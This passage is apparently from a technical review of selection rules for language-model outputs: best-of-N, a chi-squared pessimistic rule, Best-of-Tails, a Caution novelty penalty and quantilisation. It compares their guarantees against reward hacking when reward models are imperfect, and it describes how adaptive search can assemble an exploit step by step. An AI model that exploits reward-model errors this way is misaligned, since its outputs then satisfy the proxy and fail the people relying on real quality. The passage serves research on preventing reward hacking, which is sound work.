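provided that N is large enough for the search to find good answers. The first term shrinks as the search draws more candidates. The second grows because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by N. With the best N, the total is proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in the worst case, although a better rule can achieve a loss proportional to ε. If developers reduce ε to a tenth, the guarantee for best-of-N improves by a factor of 4.6, and the guarantee for the better rule by a factor of ten.

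The better rule penalises the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. For a selected distribution q, this divergence is

χ² = ½ · average of (q(y)/p(y) − 1)² over answers y from p

The average absolute error on the returned answers is at most ε · √(1 + 2χ²), so a penalty on χ² limits the effect of the reward model's errors. The KL divergence gives no such limit because it uses the logarithm of q/p. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward model, making some answers ten million times more likely gives a KL divergence of only about 0.15, but a χ² divergence of about 50,000.

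The distribution with the highest average score minus β · χ² is

q(y) = p(y) · max(0, (score(y) − θ)/β)

where θ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight of an answer grows in a straight line above the threshold, instead of exponentially as in soft best-of-N. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N answers, score them and find the θ for which their average weight is 1.
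2. Go through a further N draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first accepted answer, or one more random draw if the rule accepts none.

Huang and colleagues used the same answers for both stages in their experiments. For the five answers about the sky, β = 2 gives a threshold of about 4.7. The rule returns draw 7 39% of the time, and the average true reward is 5.7. If draw 7 had been scored correctly, at 2, the average would be 7.9.

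Once N exceeds roughly 1/β times a logarithmic factor, the guarantee no longer depends on N. The true reward may still decline as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level. The best β is about ε/√C, but a developer usually knows neither ε nor C. Huang and colleagues still consider the method an improvement, because best-of-N cannot reach the same guarantee even when ε and C are known.

In experiments with the small language model Phi-3-Mini, the pessimistic rule had higher average accuracy than best-of-N at N = 8,192 in 8 of the 12 combinations of three problem sets and four reward models, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The rule helped most when the reward model was weak. On school-level word problems with the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. The comparison favours the pessimistic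 rule because the researchers chose the best β for it but not the best N for best-of-N.

### Changing the rule from prompt to prompt

Exponential weights help when good answers are rare and the reward model is reliable near the top, while linear weights are safer when it is not. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose a mixture of the two for each prompt. The weight of an answer is

(1 + (α − 1) · score/T)^(1/(α − 1))

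where T controls the overall strength of selection and the scores lie between 0 and 1. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(score/T), the rule of soft best-of-N. At α = 2 it is a straight line.

To set α, the method looks at how the highest scores bunch together. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest and computes a Hill estimate, a standard statistic for the tail of a distribution, from the top K scores:

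κ = average of log( (1 − score ranked K + 1) / (1 − score ranked i) ), for i from 1 to K

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

The constant κ₀ is usually the median κ across prompts. If the five highest of 16 scores are 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.80, and K = 4, then κ is about 1.4. With κ₀ = 0.1, the value used in one of the tests, α is 1.93 and the weights are almost linear.

In tests with up to 1,024 candidates, best-of-N and soft best-of-N often improved and then declined, while linear weights stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than linear weights and avoided the decline. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and misleading when the scores form several clusters.

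More fundamentally, κ describes the proxy scores, not the reward model's errors. Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when many scores lie close to the maximum, but this also happens when a prompt is easy and most answers are excellent. Two reward models that produce the same set of scores for a group of candidates get the same α, even if one ranks the best answers highest and the other ranks the worst highest. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, a measure that used only the spread of the highest scores did worse than guessing.

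### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) criticise the pessimistic rule for treating all departures from the base model alike, whether or not they exploit the reward model. Their method, caution, still selects the highest-scoring response, but first subtracts a penalty from each score.

The penalty comes from a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The researchers train this predictor on answers that the base model wrote to ordinary questions, so it predicts familiar answers well and unusual ones badly. If T(y) is the reward model's representation and P(y) is the prediction, the new score is

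score(y) − λ · ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

Training requires questions but no correct answers. Each candidate needs two extra network evaluations to score, which together take about as much compute as the original score. The idea reverses a reinforcement learning method that gives agents a bonus for visiting states that a network predicts poorly.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on questions from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and also tested it on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Llama 3.2 3B generated the answers. Each cell shows the accuracy at the best N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

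| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two tasks, accuracy was highest when the system ignored the reward model and returned the most familiar answer. The penalty therefore seems to have worked partly as a selection rule of its own.

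In one GSM8K example, the reward model without the penalty ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000, even though the answer ignored the required format for the final result. The penalty moved that answer to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favouring the expected format, which would help less with open-ended questions.

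When the predictor learned to imitate a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors matched the representation more closely but were worse at detecting unusual answers, because they also predicted unfamiliar answers accurately.

An unusual answer isn't necessarily overrated, so an exceptionally good answer may get a large penalty just for being unusual. If the base model often writes confident answers with false mechanisms, the predictor will leave their scores almost unchanged because such answers are common.

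### Whether best-of-N is a poor rule

Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is suboptimal, but Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, conclude that it is optimal when the operator chooses N well. These conclusions are compatible because the two papers measure both success and the reward model's error differently.

Huang and colleagues measure the average true reward, whereas Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, which is the probability that the returned answer is better than a random answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. Suppose 99% of a base model's answers have true rewards between 0 and 0.1, and the other 1% have a true reward of 1. An answer with a reward of 1 has a win rate of 99.5%, and the best of the other answers has a win rate of 99%. A method that misses the top 1% therefore loses only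 half a percentage point of win rate, but it loses nine tenths of the achievable reward.

The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal for average reward relies on rare answers of this kind. Finding them takes a large N, which also exposes the search to the reward model's errors. Missing rare brilliant answers barely lowers the win rate, so a smaller N is enough when win rate is the measure.

Sriraman and Block also replace the squared error with the pairwise error δ, which is the share of random answer pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order, apart from adjustments for ties. They argue that this matches how developers train reward models. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N returns, and the pairwise error stays the same too. Apart from constant factors, the loss in win rate compared with an ideal model is at most

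N · δ · log(1/δ) + (the part of the ideal model that best-of-N cannot reach)

The unreachable part is the total amount by which the ideal model's answer probabilities exceed N/log(1/δ) times the base model's. Sriraman and Block prove that no other rule can guarantee a much smaller loss. The first term still grows with N, so best-of-N can still lead to reward hacking if N is too large.

Their remedy is a quantiliser with q = 1/M. Its loss is at most about

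M · δ + 1/N + (the part of the ideal model beyond M times the base model)

so the bound keeps improving as N grows. The operator still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the more common method where a decline at large N isn't a concern. They also show that the pessimistic rule can do much worse than this variant on win rate, even with the best β.

When answers are either right or wrong, each percentage point of accuracy adds half a point of win rate, so the two measures agree. Huang and colleagues also find that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal in this case, and suspect that this is why their experiments showed only small differences. The dispute therefore matters for tasks where quality varies by degree. Average reward is the better measure if rare excellent or disastrous answers matter a lot, because a disaster counts as just one loss in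 the win rate. The win rate makes more sense if people can only say which of two answers they prefer.

For real reward models, the bounds are too loose to be used to choose N. A reward model that orders 82% of pairs correctly has δ = 0.18, and at N = 6 the bound allows the largest possible loss. With ε = 0.2 and C = 10, the best guarantee for average reward, ignoring constants, allows a loss of 63% of the reward range. Real errors are usually less harmful than the worst case, so calibration on labelled answers can still find useful settings.

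### What the rules require, and what adaptive search changes

| Rule | What the operator must know | Cost when the reward model is good | Guarantee under adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with a cap | Labelled answers for choosing N | Misses good answers that need more draws | Lost |
| Quantilisation | The base model's rate of harm and an acceptable multiple of it | Never favours the very best of the top answers | Holds only relative to one complete search |
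| Soft best-of-N with HedgeTune | True rewards for a calibration set | Small, since calibration then chooses strong selection | Needs new calibration |
| Pessimistic rule | Error size and coverage, or labelled answers for choosing β | Often returns lower-scoring answers unless β is small | Lost, since ε applies to the base model's answers |
| Best-of-Tails | Suitable values of T, K and κ₀, and at least about 50 candidates | Can be too cautious when many answers are excellent | None shown |
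| Caution | A reference set of ordinary answers, without labels | Penalises unusually good answers | None shown |

All of these rules except Best-of-Tails and caution depend on candidates coming directly from the base model. In adaptive search, earlier selections have already changed what the system generates, and the final selection cannot undo this. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes many choices in a row.

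The earlier exploit with five features, each present in one sample in ten, shows why. If the search adds one feature per step, a quantiliser with q = 10% can pick from the top tenth at each step and produce the full exploit on every run. Each step stays within its limit of ten, but over five steps the limits multiply to 100,000. To keep the total at ten, the operator would have to keep the best 63% at each step, which is very weak selection.

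*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm whose running time grows moderately with the number of states. The algorithm is practical for small problems, but in text generation each partial answer is a state, and there are far too many to list.

An operator can also treat a whole adaptive search as a single draw. For example, the system could run 100 independent searches and return one of the ten highest-scoring results at random. The average harm would then be at most ten times that of a single search. This limits only the harm added by the final selection, and a single search may already return harmful answers far more often than the base model does. The method also takes 100 times as much compute as one search.

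Sriraman and Block leave guarantees for adaptive sampling to future work. Adaptive sampling also poses a problem for Caution, because a search that uses the lowered scores would favour overrated answers that still look familiar to the predictor.
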